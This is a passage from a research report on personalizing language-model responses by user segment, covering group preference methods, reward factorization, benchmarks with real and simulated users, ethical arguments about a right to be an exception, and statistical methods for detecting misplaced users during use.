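*Group Preference Alignment* (Mondal, Stokes and colleagues, 2025) extracts group preferences from real conversations with chatbots. A language model looks for signs that users were satisfied or annoyed, infers the reasons, and lists how two groups differ on each type of task. For example, novice programmers may want concepts explained, while experts want concise debugging advice. The system can add this list to the prompt or use it to fine-tune a separate model for each group.

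The table shows how often answers from the fine-tuned models won and lost against two alternatives that needed no extra training. One was the original model, and the other was the same model with a simple instruction to take on the group's persona.

| Group | Conversations | Against the original model | Against a simple instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice programmers | 5,800 | 71% won, 26% lost | 71% won, 28% lost |
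| Expert programmers | 2,200 | 53% won, 41% lost | 59% won, 41% lost |
| Writers in the US | 8,000 | 55% won, 27% lost | 77% won, 22% lost |
| Writers in China | 800 | 55% won, 21% lost | 35% won, 41% lost |

A simple instruction worked better for only one group, the one with by far the least data. The lack of data is a likely reason, as it was for the shoppers earlier in the report.

GPT-4o judged these comparisons as a typical group member, so it couldn't represent someone who is an expert in one programming language and a novice in another. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that their method works less well when preferences are highly individual or overlap between groups.

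They also ran a check that can be done before training. When they randomly swapped the expert and novice labels, the number of valid differences fell sharply, often to zero. If a builder's real labels produce no more differences than shuffled ones, there is little reason to personalize by those groups.

### Personas for uncommon preferences

Most training data record only which answer won, but the losing answer might suit someone else. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who asks whether brownies are suitable for a school cake drive. Most people prefer a plain yes, but a practical person may prefer the rejected answer, which also mentions packaging.

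Balepur and colleagues asked language models to write a one-sentence persona for someone who would prefer each answer. A student who rated 80 of these personas found those for rejected answers about as plausible as those for winning answers, but thought the former applied to fewer people. The researchers then trained a small model on questions, personas and winning answers. They compared it with a model that had ordinary preference training but was given the same persona when it answered.

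On one set of dialogues, an automated judge rated the persona-trained model more personal in 51 percent of cases with uncommon personas and less personal in 29 percent. With common personas, the figures were 33 and 40 percent. This suggests that ordinary training already covers common tastes and that extra training helps most with rarer ones. The pattern was less clear elsewhere, and on vocabulary study aids the persona-trained model's advantage was larger for common personas.

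In a pilot study, ten computer science students wrote their own personas, rated the answers, and found the persona-trained model significantly more personal. The method lets people describe themselves without choosing a cluster, but they have to know what they want and say so. An uncommon persona also describes one unusual wish about one question, which is much simpler than a person with a rare combination of tastes.

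### Whether personalization helps at all

Gârbacea argues that personalization can greatly help people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. The main numerical evidence is a gain of 15 to 30 percent on LaMP, a set of tests that compare a model's output with what each user actually wrote or chose. But that gain is an average, so some groups may have done worse, as some did in the sleep apnea data.

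*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) builds each person's reward model from a few shared parts, mixed in different proportions. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, this method ranked responses 10 to 15 percent better than a single reward model for everyone. Separate reward models for each user did poorly because they were trained only on that user's data.

Other studies have found no such benefit. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) cites work by Rezk and colleagues (2025) in which methods without personalization often matched or beat personalized ones, both in predicting choices and in the quality of the final answers.

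Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Personalized RewardBench*, which pairs an answer that meets a particular user's requirements with one deliberately written without regard to them. The best general model they tested picked the right answer at most 75.9 percent of the time. Among models built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model, a general reward model beat every personalized one on arts and on society, and roughly matched the best of them on lifestyle questions.

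This comparison put the personalized methods at a disadvantage. Each user contributed only one question, so methods designed to learn from several questions per user had to be adapted. The task may also have been easier for general models than intended. Human raters scored the rejected answers between 4.3 and 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others 4.9 or higher, so a model could often pick the right answer without any information about the user.

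Kang offers a theoretical explanation for the mixed results. The theory assumes that all users judge answers by the same features but give them different weights. For the chatbot in the worked example, a simplified version would be:

score = weight for length × length + weight for technicality × technicality

If each user gives length and technicality equal weight, positive for some users and negative for others, their choices reveal only the combined effect of the two features. The system then can't learn how to serve someone who wants short but technical answers. It needs users whose weights differ in enough ways to separate the effects of every feature that could change which answer is best. Kang proves that if users are this diverse, a simple learning method's total loss stays limited however long it runs. If they aren't, the loss keeps growing for a broad class of methods.

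On this theory, people with rare combinations of tastes help a system learn to serve others, much as active niche users improved recommendations for everyone. But the theory covers only a fixed set of users whose tastes stay the same and depend on the shared features. It doesn't apply to a person who cares about something that no other user's choices reveal. It also doesn't show that a lack of diversity caused the disappointing results in earlier studies.

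### Replacing simulated users with real people

Many tests of personalization use invented users, who tend to be simpler than real ones. One experiment by Wang and colleagues used seven personas, each with a single favourite type of music. They included a 40-year-old mechanic who loved metal and a 13-year-old student who loved pop. Every persona wrote positive reviews of its favourite genre and negative reviews of all the others, so no persona liked more than one. A test on such users can't show how a system treats people who fall between segments.

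In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) compared simulated users with real ones. They collected 550 conversations from 50 people and divided personalization into three steps: inferring facts about the user, choosing which facts matter for a new question, and writing the answer.

The first step was much less reliable with real conversations. Human annotators found problems with 22 percent more of the inferred facts than with simulated conversations. In just over half of the doubtful cases, the model had generalized too far, for instance by inferring from one translation request that someone was learning French. In others, it had treated the content of a task, such as the work history in a fictional cover letter, as information about the user. Errors like these could put a person in the wrong segment even if a good one exists.

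In the second step, human annotators marked about 20 percent of the facts as relevant to a new question, while language models marked 40 to 60 percent. For the third step, Zhang and colleagues gave the models only the facts that humans had marked. Even so, annotators judged 54.6 percent of the personalized answers no better than generic ones. The best models' answers scored only slightly above neutral on average.

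Language models acting as judges gave higher ratings than people did, and even the best agreed only modestly with human ratings. Several of the models rewarded answers that merely mentioned a fact about the user, with phrases such as "given your interest in machine learning". These results are a reason to distrust the large gains reported in studies that rely on automated judges, including some of the studies above.

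The human ratings are also limited, because the three annotators rated answers written for other people and agreed with each other only moderately. Averaging their ratings could hide an answer that suited an unusual person well. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the person who receives the answer should ultimately judge it.

An unfiltered sample of real users was about as varied as simulated users. By one measure of how much users' inferred traits differed, the real users scored 0.656 and three simulated datasets scored between 0.649 and 0.706. Many of the real users only asked about coding. The score for real users rose to 0.737 after the researchers selected active users for diversity. A builder who tests on a random sample of real users may therefore include few unusual people.

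### Measuring the loss for each user

*PAFO* (2026) is one of the few studies to report accuracy user by user. It tests three personalized reward-model methods on two datasets and finds that they work less well for people whose preferences are rare in the training data. Like collaborative filtering, these methods learn mostly from other people's choices, so they have the same difficulty with grey sheep.

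Many datasets don't allow such an analysis. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses votes from Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models. It finds that when one model is told what the user likes, its answers win 68 percent of the time, about the same rate as choosing among ten models. Arena links only some votes to the same person, mostly within one sitting, so the study can't separate lasting tastes from passing ones. The study also scored answers with an estimated model of users' preferences, which gave credit for links even when they didn't work.

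A builder who has repeated choices from the same people can hide some of each user's choices, as is done with ratings in recommender systems, and test whether the reward model for that user's best cluster predicts them better than the general reward model does. The builder must find the best cluster without using the hidden choices, because otherwise its model could look better by luck. If ten reward models were all guessing and the builder picked whichever did best on 20 choices, that model would typically get about 13 of them right.

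Twenty choices are also too few to judge one person reliably. A reward model that is right 65 percent of the time will usually get between 9 and 17 of them right. The builder can repeat the test later with new choices from the users for whom the general model did better. If the two models are equally good for these users, the general model will do better again for about half of them. If it does better again for most of them, many of these users probably fit no cluster.

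## Deciding what is owed to people the rule does not fit

The losses in the last three sections measure how well systems serve people, but not how much loss is acceptable. In the worked example, segments cut the chatbot users' mean loss from 20 to 2 and left about 1.7 percent of users worse off than under the general model. One builder might call this a success while another might think it wrongs the 1.7 percent, and more measurements wouldn't settle their disagreement.

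A builder has to take a position anyway, because that position determines the thresholds in every later step, such as how much evidence of a poor fit should trigger an alarm and when the system should stop using the segment model.

### Average gains and individual burdens

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) argue in *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them* that an action is permissible only if it follows principles that each person affected could reasonably endorse. This differs from adding up everyone's gains and losses and choosing the system with the best total. Under their test, people have to compare their own burdens with other people's, so they can't reject an arrangement merely because it burdens them. A viewer who gets poor film suggestions has little to complain about if the alternative is worse suggestions for everyone else. A patient has a much stronger complaint about a drug that is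 likely to injure her, even if thousands of others benefit slightly.

Rubel and colleagues use the example of IMPACT, a scoring system for teachers in Washington, DC. The city's schools fired roughly the lowest-scoring 2 percent of teachers in 2010 and 5 percent in 2011. A large part of the score came from students' test results, although the American Statistical Association says that teachers account for only about 1 to 14 percent of the variation in those results. Rubel and colleagues note that the errors may have fallen evenly across teachers, but argue that firing someone on this basis is still wrong because teachers could not reasonably endorse such a system. Since this argument does not require errors to fall more heavily on one group, it could also protect users who fit no segment and may share no trait that a comparison between groups would reveal.

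### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, apply a similar idea to any rule learned from data, such as a formula that scores loan applicants. They reject the presumption that a rule with high average accuracy is suitable for whoever comes next. Their argument has four premises:

1. Every such rule is wrong for some people, through no fault of their own.
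2. Nobody can identify all these people in advance.
3. High average accuracy therefore doesn't show that the rule suits a particular person.
4. A decision-maker who might seriously harm someone needs good grounds for thinking that the rule suits that person.

They conclude that decision-makers must take care to rule out that a person is an exception, and must take more care when the possible harm is greater. A cursory check is enough for a trivial decision, but when a decision could be very harmful, the decision-maker should presume that the person is an exception until there is enough evidence against it.

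Their defence of the second premise is too quick. They argue that anyone who could identify the exceptions would already know the right decisions and wouldn't need the rule. But a typicality test can show that the chatbot user at (3,9) is unlike the rest of segment B without showing what to serve instead. So builders can find some exceptions in advance, which strengthens the case for looking for them.

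The fourth premise is a moral claim, and Cen and Raghavan support it with an example from criminal law. In 1976, the US Supreme Court ruled against mandatory death sentences because courts must consider the offender's character and record, and the circumstances of the crime, before imposing one.

A decision-maker can consider three factors when judging whether a rule fits a particular person. Individualization is how much relevant information about the person the rule takes into account. Uncertainty is how much doubt remains about the prediction. Harm determines how much individualization and certainty the decision-maker needs.

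Individualization alone isn't enough because uncertainty has two sources. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and future events, so no data available at the time can remove it. Cen and Raghavan imagine an official who must decide whether to confine a newborn for life as a future murderer. Even a rule that used every fact about the child would leave far too much uncertainty to justify confinement.

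As with grey sheep and inconsistent users, the difference matters when choosing a remedy, because a different model can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. But high uncertainty of either kind is a reason not to take a harmful step.

The right doesn't let people overturn a decision just because they dislike it. It also differs from a legal right to correct an error, because even a correct decision can violate it. If a judge sentenced people by tossing a coin, some sentences would be correct, but the method would still be unfit for sentencing.

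The main practical effect of Cen and Raghavan's proposal is to shift the burden of proof. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after consulting a risk score whose method was a trade secret. In 2016, the state's Supreme Court rejected his challenge, partly because including gender made the score more accurate. Cen and Raghavan argue that accuracy is an average, so it doesn't show that the score suited Loomis. Under their proposal, the people using the score would have to justify applying it to him.

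### A film, a chatbot and a treatment

A poor film suggestion does almost no harm, and the viewer can ignore it. The right therefore requires very little for each suggestion. But small harms can add up when a system repeats a mistake, so the service should still check whether some users get poor suggestions month after month.

Repetition matters even more when many organizations use the same software. Suppose ten employers each have a 50 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. If their mistakes are unrelated, all ten will reject about one qualified applicant in 1,000. If they all use the same program and it makes the same mistake each time, all ten will reject half of qualified applicants.

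Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot about a drug interaction and is told to ask a pharmacist. One such answer wastes a few seconds. The harm is greater if the chatbot keeps leaving out technical details the pharmacist needs, especially if its answers don't indicate that anything is missing. If the pharmacist has already mentioned their job, this is an easily corrected failure of individualization, because the system has the relevant fact and doesn't use it.

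The treatment case is harder. In the stroke example from the section on medicine, the subgroup results were compatible with the drug either preventing or causing strokes in older women. Cen and Raghavan advise decision-makers to choose the less harmful option when uncertainty is too high. That works for the newborn, but here both giving and withholding the drug could lead to a stroke. The right gives the doctor a strong reason to find out more about the patient, but it doesn't determine what to do if the uncertainty remains.

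### The objection that every prediction generalizes

Critics can argue that nobody can be treated as an individual in the way this right seems to promise. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a skilled driver who pays more for insurance because red sports cars like theirs have more accidents. The driver objects to being lumped together with reckless owners of similar cars. The insurer could also consider the driver's record or a driving test, but it would then be relying on what happened to other people with similar records or scores. Each addition makes the comparison group smaller, but the prediction still depends on other people.

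Handing the decision to a human doesn't avoid this. A doctor's judgment about one patient draws on experience with earlier patients, and *Differences that make a difference* describes profiling as a universal feature of human thinking. "Treat me as an individual" may therefore mean only "use more features". If so, it is a request for accuracy and has no special moral force.

Several philosophers reach similar conclusions. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018) quotes Frederick Schauer's suggestion that the supposed wrong of relying on sound generalizations "may not even be plausible". Richard Arneson also sees nothing wrong with responding to people based on statistical indicators. Beeghly adds the example of a lost five-year-old who asks someone in a shop uniform for help, and who does nothing wrong by judging that stranger entirely by apparent group membership.

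Using more features can also make predictions worse, because it leaves fewer similar patients to learn from. If a drug helps 30 percent of patients of a certain kind and a trial includes only four of them, there is a 24 percent chance that it helps none of the four. A doctor who relied on that result would give a similar patient very poor advice, even though it was highly individualized.

This objection refutes any demand that systems stop generalizing, but it applies much less to Cen and Raghavan's argument that decision-makers should recognize when a generalization is too weak for the harm it could cause. They themselves make the same point about small comparison groups.

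### What treatment as an individual could still mean

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that all such judgments generalize. On his definition, which Beeghly quotes, treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information reasonably available, including statistics. The chatbot that ignores the pharmacist's job fails this test, though a film service that knows only three of a viewer's ratings may pass.

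Beeghly objects that the definition would apply equally well to a cup in a cupboard, so it doesn't explain why people in particular deserve this treatment. In practice, a company could also make information unavailable by never asking for it, so a builder who uses this test should count as available any facts that the system could easily have asked for.

In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson (2020) distinguishes respecting a person's individuality from making detailed, case-by-case decisions. To illustrate respect for individuality, he cites a woman who wished her doctor would treat her "as an individual and not as my weight". He reads her complaint as mainly that the doctor related to her as if nothing else about her mattered.

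Eidelson argues that people are individuals in the moral sense because they shape their own lives. Respecting them requires giving reasonable weight to available evidence of their choices and remembering that they may choose differently in the future. Respecting them never requires ignoring true and relevant statistics. The pharmacist's career is one such choice, so a chatbot's operator has a reason to take it into account even when ignoring it would do very little practical harm.

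This helps less with patients who don't fit the rule for reasons unrelated to their choices. Someone whose muscle mass distorts a kidney test mainly wants an accurate result. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, also doubt that individuality and autonomy are the same thing. They argue that wrongly locking someone up violates their autonomy but doesn't obviously disregard their individuality. They propose paying attention to people's agency, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions behind what they do.

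A more radical reply is that some decisions require judging each case without generalizing from earlier ones. Binns (2018), in *Imagining Data, Between Laplace's Demon and the Rule of Succession*, points out that even if everyone with certain features has acted one way, the next person with those features may not. A participant in one of his studies objected to a refused loan on similar grounds: "He isn't the same person."

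Binns argues that the data builders would need to catch the exceptions may never exist. A bank, for instance, can't learn which rejected applicants would have repaid their loans. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) adds that a trained model gives the same result to everyone with the same features, however many features it uses. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022), Binns concludes that only human judgment can do justice to individual cases.

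That conclusion is too strong if human judgment also depends on past cases. But people can notice a relevant fact nobody planned for. The textbook chapter describes a system for allocating state-funded care that asked whether applicants had any foot problems. An assessor recorded no foot problems for one applicant because the applicant was an amputee. A person who looked at the whole case could have seen that this answer defeated the purpose of the question. A chatbot that reads free text can also take in some unexpected facts, so this advantage isn't unique to humans.

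### Expense, gaming and consistency

Looking for exceptions costs money. The detector described in the section on recommender systems flagged 135,000 of a service's million users, of whom 40,000 were misfits. If staff spent ten minutes on each flag, that would take 22,500 hours, or about 34 minutes for each real misfit. That is far too much time for film suggestions but reasonable for a decision about surgery.

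Cen and Raghavan would let a decision-maker defend a rule by showing that a better procedure would require significant resources or disproportionately harm others. The person affected could respond with a procedure that avoids both problems. Many builders would struggle to use this defence because they already have a general model and can serve it at little extra cost.

People also have more reason to claim an exception falsely when it gives access to something scarce or dangerous. Someone might pose as a pharmacist to get information about lethal doses, but nobody gains much by pretending to have unusual taste in films. Suppose 5 percent of users are real exceptions and all of them ask for different treatment. If 5 percent of the other users make false claims, almost half of all claims will be false. Asking for proof would reduce false claims, but it would also burden the people the exception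 is meant to help.

Case-by-case decisions can also be inconsistent. The textbook chapter says this matters because similar people may get different results, and because people can't plan if they don't know how an institution will decide. Binns warns that applying human judgment unevenly can create its own inequity. For example, a service that reviews only the cases of people who complain will favour those with the time and confidence to do so. Fixed criteria for when to review a case would reduce this problem and still leave room for judgment within the review.

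### A rule that ties effort to stakes

A builder can start by comparing two expected harms:

expected harm of using the segment model = p × h

expected harm of using the fallback = (1 − p) × c

The system can do harm by serving the segment model to someone it doesn't fit or by withholding it from someone it does fit. It should choose the option with the smaller expected harm. If the two harms are equal, it should stop using the segment model when the probability that the segment is wrong for this user exceeds 50 percent. If serving the wrong model is nine times as harmful as withholding the right one, the threshold is 10 percent. About 30 percent of the detector's flags were right, so a flag would justify a switch at the 10 percent threshold but not at the 50 percent one.

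Even a perfect check is worth at most the smaller of the two expected harms. Suppose p is 30 percent. If either mistake about a film does a viewer harm equivalent to 10 cents, a check is worth at most 3 cents. If either mistake about a treatment does harm equivalent to $10,000, a check is worth up to $3,000, or up to $100 if p is only 1 percent. Checking therefore deserves more effort when the stakes are higher and when it is less clear which option is better.

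Reversibility affects h. A user who notices the problem and corrects the system might get only two bad replies, but there could be hundreds if nobody notices. When harm can't be undone, the check has to happen before the harm can occur.

This calculation needs two additions. When the possible harm is serious or irreversible, the builder should have positive evidence that the segment suits people like this user, and small gains to many others shouldn't outweigh the risk. Otherwise, a large enough total benefit could justify confining the newborn. The system should also use relevant facts people have given about themselves whenever this is easy and safe, even if the stakes are low.

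| Case | Harm if the segment is wrong | Can it be undone? | Effort required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film suggestion | a little wasted time | yes | regular checks for users who are served badly again and again |
| Chatbot talks down to an expert | wasted time, sometimes missing information | yes, if the user notices | use what the user has already said |
| Treatment chosen by subgroup | injury or death | often not | examine the patient's own measurements and circumstances before treatment |

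People who care only about total welfare would accept the calculation but reject the extra protection against serious harm, because that protection can lower the total. Those who share Schauer's doubts could accept the whole rule as a way to avoid harmful mistakes while denying that anyone has a right to be treated as an individual. Someone who believes that serious cases must be judged only on their own merits would reject the calculation, because p comes from data about other people. Anyone who puts consistency first would object to the reviews unless the criteria for exceptions were also fixed in advance.

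## Detecting during use that someone is in the wrong segment

Once a system is in use, every choice a person makes is new evidence about their segment. The system needs that evidence to determine whether another segment would fit the person better and whether any segment fits well enough. It can move the user to a better-fitting segment, but moving them won't help if none fits well enough.

### Why membership probability isn't enough

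Membership probability compares segments only with each other, so it answers only the first question. Collecting more data can make it more misleading. Suppose segments A and B are equally large, and each segment's model gives a probability of 0.8 to the option it expects a user to choose. A user makes 100 choices between two options. A's model predicts 50 of them correctly and B's predicts 40. Each of the ten extra correct predictions multiplies the odds in favour of A by four, which brings them to about a million to one. The membership probability for A is then 0.999999, although A's model predicted no better than chance.

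A typicality test measures how unusual a person is, so it would catch some of these users, but it may also flag unusual people whom the system serves well.

### Comparing the segment model with the general model

A more direct test is to check which model better predicts the user's own choices. Both models state a probability for each option before the user chooses, and the system keeps a running total:

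change in total = ln(segment model's probability for the chosen option / general model's probability for it)

The natural logarithm, ln, lets the system add up evidence instead of multiplying probabilities. A rising total favours the segment model over the general model, and a falling total does the reverse.

Suppose the chatbot sometimes offers a user two answers. The segment model gives one answer a 0.8 probability of being picked and the other 0.2, while the general model gives each 0.5. If the user picks the first answer, the total changes by ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If the user picks the second, it changes by ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. After five picks of each kind, the total is −2.23. The ten choices are then about nine times as likely under the general model as under the segment model, which is evidence against the segment.

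A disagreement counts almost twice as much as an agreement because the segment model was confident and wrong, so the total tends to fall for anyone who picks the expected answer less than 66 percent of the time. For someone who picks it 60 percent of the time, the segment model still guesses better than a coin toss, but it is too confident. If it gave the same answers a probability of 0.6, it would beat the general model. A builder should try lowering the model's confidence in this way before concluding that the segment doesn't fit.

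Real general models usually do better than a coin toss. Ma and colleagues' general reward models did well without information about the user, which they attribute partly to the overlap between personal requirements and things most people want, such as a clear structure. If the general model gives 0.7 to its preferred answer and both models prefer the same one, the total rises by 0.13 or falls by 0.41. If they prefer different answers, it rises by 0.98 or falls by 1.25. The system will therefore learn faster from pairs on which the models disagree.

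Choices made in one conversation may also share a cause, such as a request the system misunderstood. Five disagreements in one afternoon are weaker evidence than five spread over a month, so a builder could limit how much any one conversation adds to the total.

### How much evidence is enough

The probability that the segment is wrong depends on how likely a misfit was beforehand as well as on the new evidence, so evidence of 9 to 1 against the segment doesn't by itself make that probability 90 percent. If 5 percent of users fit no segment, the odds start at 19 to 1 in favour of the segment. After the five agreements and five disagreements, they are still about 2 to 1 in its favour, and the probability of a misfit is 33 percent. If an earlier check had already raised that probability to 30 percent, the same ten choices would raise it to 80 percent.

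The threshold also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. The table applies the rule from the previous section to a user who starts with a 5 percent probability of being a misfit.

| Which mistake is worse | Stop using the segment model when the probability of a misfit exceeds | Evidence needed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving the wrong model, nine times as harmful | 10% | 2.1 to 1 | −0.75 |
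| Both equally harmful | 50% | 19 to 1 | −2.94 |
| Withholding the right model, nine times as harmful | 90% | 171 to 1 | −5.14 |

In the first row, a single disagreement at the start is enough for a user to lose the segment's model. A fifth of the users who fit the segment would lose it after their first choice, although later agreements could restore it.

### Checking after every choice

Frequent checks give a system more chances to raise a false alarm. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon simulated 1,000 surveys in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), in which the feature they tested had no effect on people's choices. They checked the results after every 10 respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. An ordinary significance test, which should give a false alarm 5 percent of the time, gave one at some point in about 35 percent of the surveys. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without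 Pain* (2016) points out that this figure approaches 100 percent with unlimited checking.

The running total avoids this problem. It can be converted to a ratio, the likelihood of the user's choices under the general model divided by their likelihood under the segment model. If the segment model is right about a user, each choice multiplies this ratio by 0.625 with a probability of 0.8, and by 2.5 with a probability of 0.2. On average the ratio stays the same, because 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1. A ratio that starts at 1, never goes below zero and keeps an average of 1 will ever reach 20 for at most one user in 20. A system that raises an alarm only at 20, which corresponds to a total of −3.0, will therefore wrongly flag at most 5 percent of well-fitting users, however often it checks. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) developed this kind of guarantee for companies that monitor website experiments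 as results come in.

A user who picks the expected answer only half the time will reach a score of −3.0 after about 15 choices on average. But if a service has 950,000 users who fit their segments, a 5 percent error rate allows up to 47,500 false alarms. Raising the threshold from 20 to 1,000 lowers that maximum to 950 and increases the average number of choices needed for detection to about 33.

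An alarm shows that the segment model's probabilities are wrong for this user, but it doesn't prove that the general model is better on average. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) provides a way to test this with almost no assumptions about how the outcomes arise. Choe and Ramdas used it to compare two sets of forecasts for 25,165 baseball games. Betting odds were more accurate on average than FiveThirtyEight's forecasts, but the evidence became clear only after about 10,000 games. If two models differ only slightly, one person may never make enough choices to show which is better.

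### Users who change

A long period of good fit can hide a later change. If a user picks the expected answer 80 percent of the time for 100 choices, the total rises to about 19. If their tastes then change and they pick it only half the time, the total takes about 100 more choices to fall to −3.0.

A simple solution is to cap the total at zero. The system would then detect the same change after about 12 choices. However, each return to zero in effect starts a new test, so the 5 percent limit no longer holds. A user who fits the segment would trigger a false alarm about once every 160 choices. With a threshold of −6.9, false alarms would be several thousand choices apart, but detection would take about 30 choices.

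Users' preferences and writing seem to change often. *MEMOIR* (2026), a study of recommender systems, reports substantial changes in preference even among the quarter of users who changed least. *WASP* (2026) measures how well different samples of text help a model predict a person's writing. For product reviews, the person's oldest text had only about half the advantage over a stranger's text that their most recent text had. For scientific abstracts, the figure was only 7 percent, though researchers may simply have moved to new topics.

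*SPRInG* (2026) notes that the difficulty is distinguishing a lasting change from passing noise. *FleetPilot* (2026) points out that preferences can also depend on the request. For example, a pharmacist may want technical answers about drugs and simple ones about cooking. A single total would mix the two, so a builder with enough data could keep a separate total for each broad topic.

### Estimating uncertainty about a user

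Some newer systems estimate how uncertain they are about each user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) uses reward factorization, the approach described earlier that builds each person's reward model from a few shared parts. From a small set of the person's choices, the system estimates their position on a map of preferences and a spread around it that represents uncertainty. It then weights the shared parts by how close they are to the person. These weights always add up to 1, so, like membership probabilities, they can't show that a user is far from every part.

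The spread doesn't reliably identify misfits either. Every additional choice reduces it, even one that contradicts the others. If four choices each have a spread of 1, the combined spread is 0.5, whether all four point to the same place on the map or two point to each end. The system can give an ambiguous choice a wider spread, which may be why a user whose ten choices covered five styles had a larger spread than one whose ten choices covered two. But a small spread can simply mean that the system has a lot of data.

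Lee and colleagues tested the method on PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. They sorted users absent from the training data into three groups by uncertainty, and their method was the most accurate in every group. Overall, it predicted 61.6 percent of these users' choices, a small gain over the 60.2 percent predicted by a general reward model. Two of the other four personalized methods did worse than the general model, and in a simulation with very diverse users, all four did worse for new users. Designers of a live system should therefore not assume that personalization will help a newcomer.

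The method may be more useful for improving the probabilities that the running total depends on. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 8.4 percentage points for the general model and 2.7 for the new method. On one version of a text-summary dataset, however, the new method's gap was slightly larger than the general model's.

A model can also fail to distinguish between answers at all. In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) had a language model write up to 30 candidate texts for each request, then used a reward model trained on one user's data to choose among them. For 5 of 20 users on product reviews and 6 of 30 on news headlines, the reward model gave nearly the same score to every candidate. This was more common among users whose candidates were all about equally close to what they had written, which gave the model little to learn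 from. A lack of data was not the main cause, since these users had long histories.

Such a model could keep the running total from detecting a wrong segment. If it and the general model both give every option a probability of 0.5, each choice adds ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, and the system never raises an alarm. A builder should therefore also check how much each model's predictions vary for each user.

Zhang and He trained the reward model to estimate its own error as well as the score. Training then gave less weight to examples the model couldn't predict, and the near-constant predictions disappeared on all five tasks. But the error estimate didn't help to choose between candidates. On headlines, choosing by score alone produced a word overlap of 0.179 with the user's real headline, and the largest penalty for uncertainty lowered it to 0.169. One likely reason is that the error estimates hardly differed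 among the best candidates. An uncertainty estimate that improves training may therefore be a poor guide to decisions during use.

### How a wrong segment hides the evidence against it

Misplaced users are hard to detect mainly because a system records reactions only to what it has served. Suppose a viewer prefers documentaries, but a film service has put them in a segment for action fans and shows them only action films. On 20 of 50 visits, they settle for one. Their history now contains 20 action films and no documentaries, so it looks like an action fan's. Adding up more visits like these can't correct the error, because the service never offers a choice that an action fan and a documentary fan would clearly make differently.

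The system therefore has to show some content that doesn't depend on the segment, but this increases the average loss. In the worked example, the chatbot's users have a mean loss of 2 with their segment models and 20 with the general model. If the chatbot used the general model for one reply in ten, the mean loss would rise to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8, almost double. Showing both answers side by side would increase the loss less because users could take the one they prefer, but they would have more to read.

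A builder can reduce this drawback further by offering such choices mostly to new users and to those whose total has started to fall. But every user should get a few, because the total may never fall for someone whose segment keeps evidence of a mismatch from appearing.

Two simulations suggest that variety helps when preferences change. *PREFER* (2026) describes a system that learns which aspects of a product to emphasize in review summaries. When a simulated user's interest moved from one aspect to another, a version that randomly varied its selection adapted better than one that did not, though both lagged behind the change. In *PEARL* (2026), 75 percent of simulated users changed their preferences over three rounds and then kept the new ones. By the tenth round, a system that had explored during the change was 3.6 points ahead of one that always served its current best guess. The advantage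 might be smaller for people whose preferences keep changing, since what the system learns would soon be out of date.

Varied content is unsuitable when a bad choice could do serious harm. A hospital can't give a patient a treatment that probably won't suit them just to test their segment, so it has to rely on measurements and earlier trials.

### Rephrasing, edits and abandoned sessions

Most people rarely choose between two answers, but their ordinary behaviour can also suggest that their segment fits them poorly. They may rephrase a request, correct the system, edit its draft or leave. People do these things often, but for many other reasons too.

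Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled user messages in two public collections of chatbot conversations. They counted rephrasing, corrections and requests for clarification as negative feedback. In one collection, 30 of 34 second messages from users contained feedback, and in the other, 43 of 74 did. Most feedback was negative. If negative feedback is this common, a single rephrased request is weak evidence that someone is in the wrong segment.

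Automatic detection adds more errors. When GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, labelled whole conversations, only 61 percent of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found 36 percent of all the messages that did. Newer models may do better, but a builder should measure both rates before using such labels.

A user may also be reacting to a mistake that would bother anyone. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a language model judged that 47.9 percent of negative feedback should apply to everyone who asked the same question. Some of the rest was personal, as when someone asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. Developers improving a general model would discard this personal feedback, but it is the most likely to reveal that a user is in the wrong segment. Even so, a user who asks for one vegan recipe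 may only be cooking for a vegan guest.

Users' reactions are still needed when a language model judges the answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at real conversations in which one revised answer had fixed the user's complaint and another had not. An automated judge preferred the fixed answer in only 34 to 54 percent of cases, depending on which model had written the revisions. These figures are uncertain because a second automated judge decided which answers had fixed the complaint, and it agreed only weakly with human checks on this data.

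When a user edits a chatbot's draft, the edit shows what they wanted instead. Someone who keeps deleting introductory explanations probably wants fewer of them. But people also edit to correct facts or to follow an employer's house style, so a builder should look for the same kind of change across unrelated tasks.

Abandoned sessions are harder to interpret. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for finding failures in AI agents, treats an abrupt end to a session as strong evidence of dissatisfaction, equal to a thumbs-down. That may be reasonable if the agent was halfway through a task, but a person who asks a chatbot one question and leaves may have got a good answer. The system also scores each session by its strongest signal, so weaker signals never add up. It could miss someone who is mildly dissatisfied in a hundred sessions, which is the pattern that being in the wrong segment would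 produce.

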